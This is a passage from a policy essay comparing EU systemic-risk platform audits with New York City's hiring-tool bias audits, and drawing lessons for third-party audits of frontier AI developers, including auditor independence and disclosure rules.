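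The EU audits of systemic risk fit this description because auditors could confirm that a platform had a process for assessing risk without learning whether its users were any safer. The New York audit based on random scores is an even clearer case of ritual. Such audits can still reassure people. Gerchick and colleagues quote one vendor as saying its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

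Other results fit Power's argument less well. Auditors who were only providing comfort would hardly have given most platforms a negative overall opinion. The argument also explains the audits that New York employers published better than it explains why most employers in the study published none, since those employers were not using an audit to reassure anybody.

The EU's negative opinions may have had little effect simply because a platform that receives one only has to reply to the auditor's recommendations unless the Commission acts, whereas the SEC normally insists on a clean opinion. A negative opinion is also unlikely to embarrass a platform much when more than four in five receive one.

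### Whether better rules would have worked

Defenders of auditing can blame the rules in both places. Raji and colleagues warned in 2022, before New York's law took effect, that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone accountable, and that companies in the hiring industry had already used audits to disguise deeper failures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says New York's law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The Gujarat experiment supports blaming the rules, because the same pollution auditors reported far more honestly under better ones.

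Wright and colleagues suggest extending New York's law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and considering a minimum impact ratio. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public collection of audit reports, so that nobody has to search hundreds of websites.

This defence is convincing for New York, which may soon provide a partial test of it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. If many more employers publish audits under the same law, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem.

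The defence that the rules were at fault is weaker for the EU, where the Commission decides who is covered and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Auditors there still avoided judging systemic risk, largely because nobody had defined how much a platform must do to reduce it. The Commission could forbid auditors to withhold conclusions, but without clearer criteria the auditors would mostly give personal opinions. Defenders can also too easily blame the rules after any audit scheme fails, so they should say in advance which change they expect to improve which result.

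### What to expect at frontier developers

New York's problem with scope should be smaller for frontier AI. American laws and bills mostly use computing power and money to define which companies they cover, and these criteria cover so few companies that people would notice a missing report. But developers could have the same reason as New York's employers to hide a bad result, since an audit that describes a known weakness could help someone sue them. Lawmakers could require the auditor to send the full report directly to a regulator so the developer cannot withhold it.

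The EU's experience is probably a better guide to how audits of AI developers would work. Judging whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level is at least as open-ended as judging whether a platform has reduced systemic risk. Accounting firms would probably check that the developer followed its own procedures and avoid saying whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They might also withhold a conclusion during a government investigation, when the public would most want one.

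Specialist evaluators may be bolder, as METR has been with Anthropic, but METR does not depend on developers' fees. FTI was also bold, and X replaced it. American finance has a partial remedy, which is that a listed company that changes auditors must disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, and the old auditor must say publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule would be easy to write for AI developers.

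Neither case shows whether audits reduce harm. Too many employers are missing from New York's published ratios to tell whether hiring became fairer, and the EU's audit opinions cover compliance with the Act rather than harm. Researchers could study millions of job applications to find bias that the audits had missed, but catastrophes would be too rare to check audits of frontier developers in the same way.
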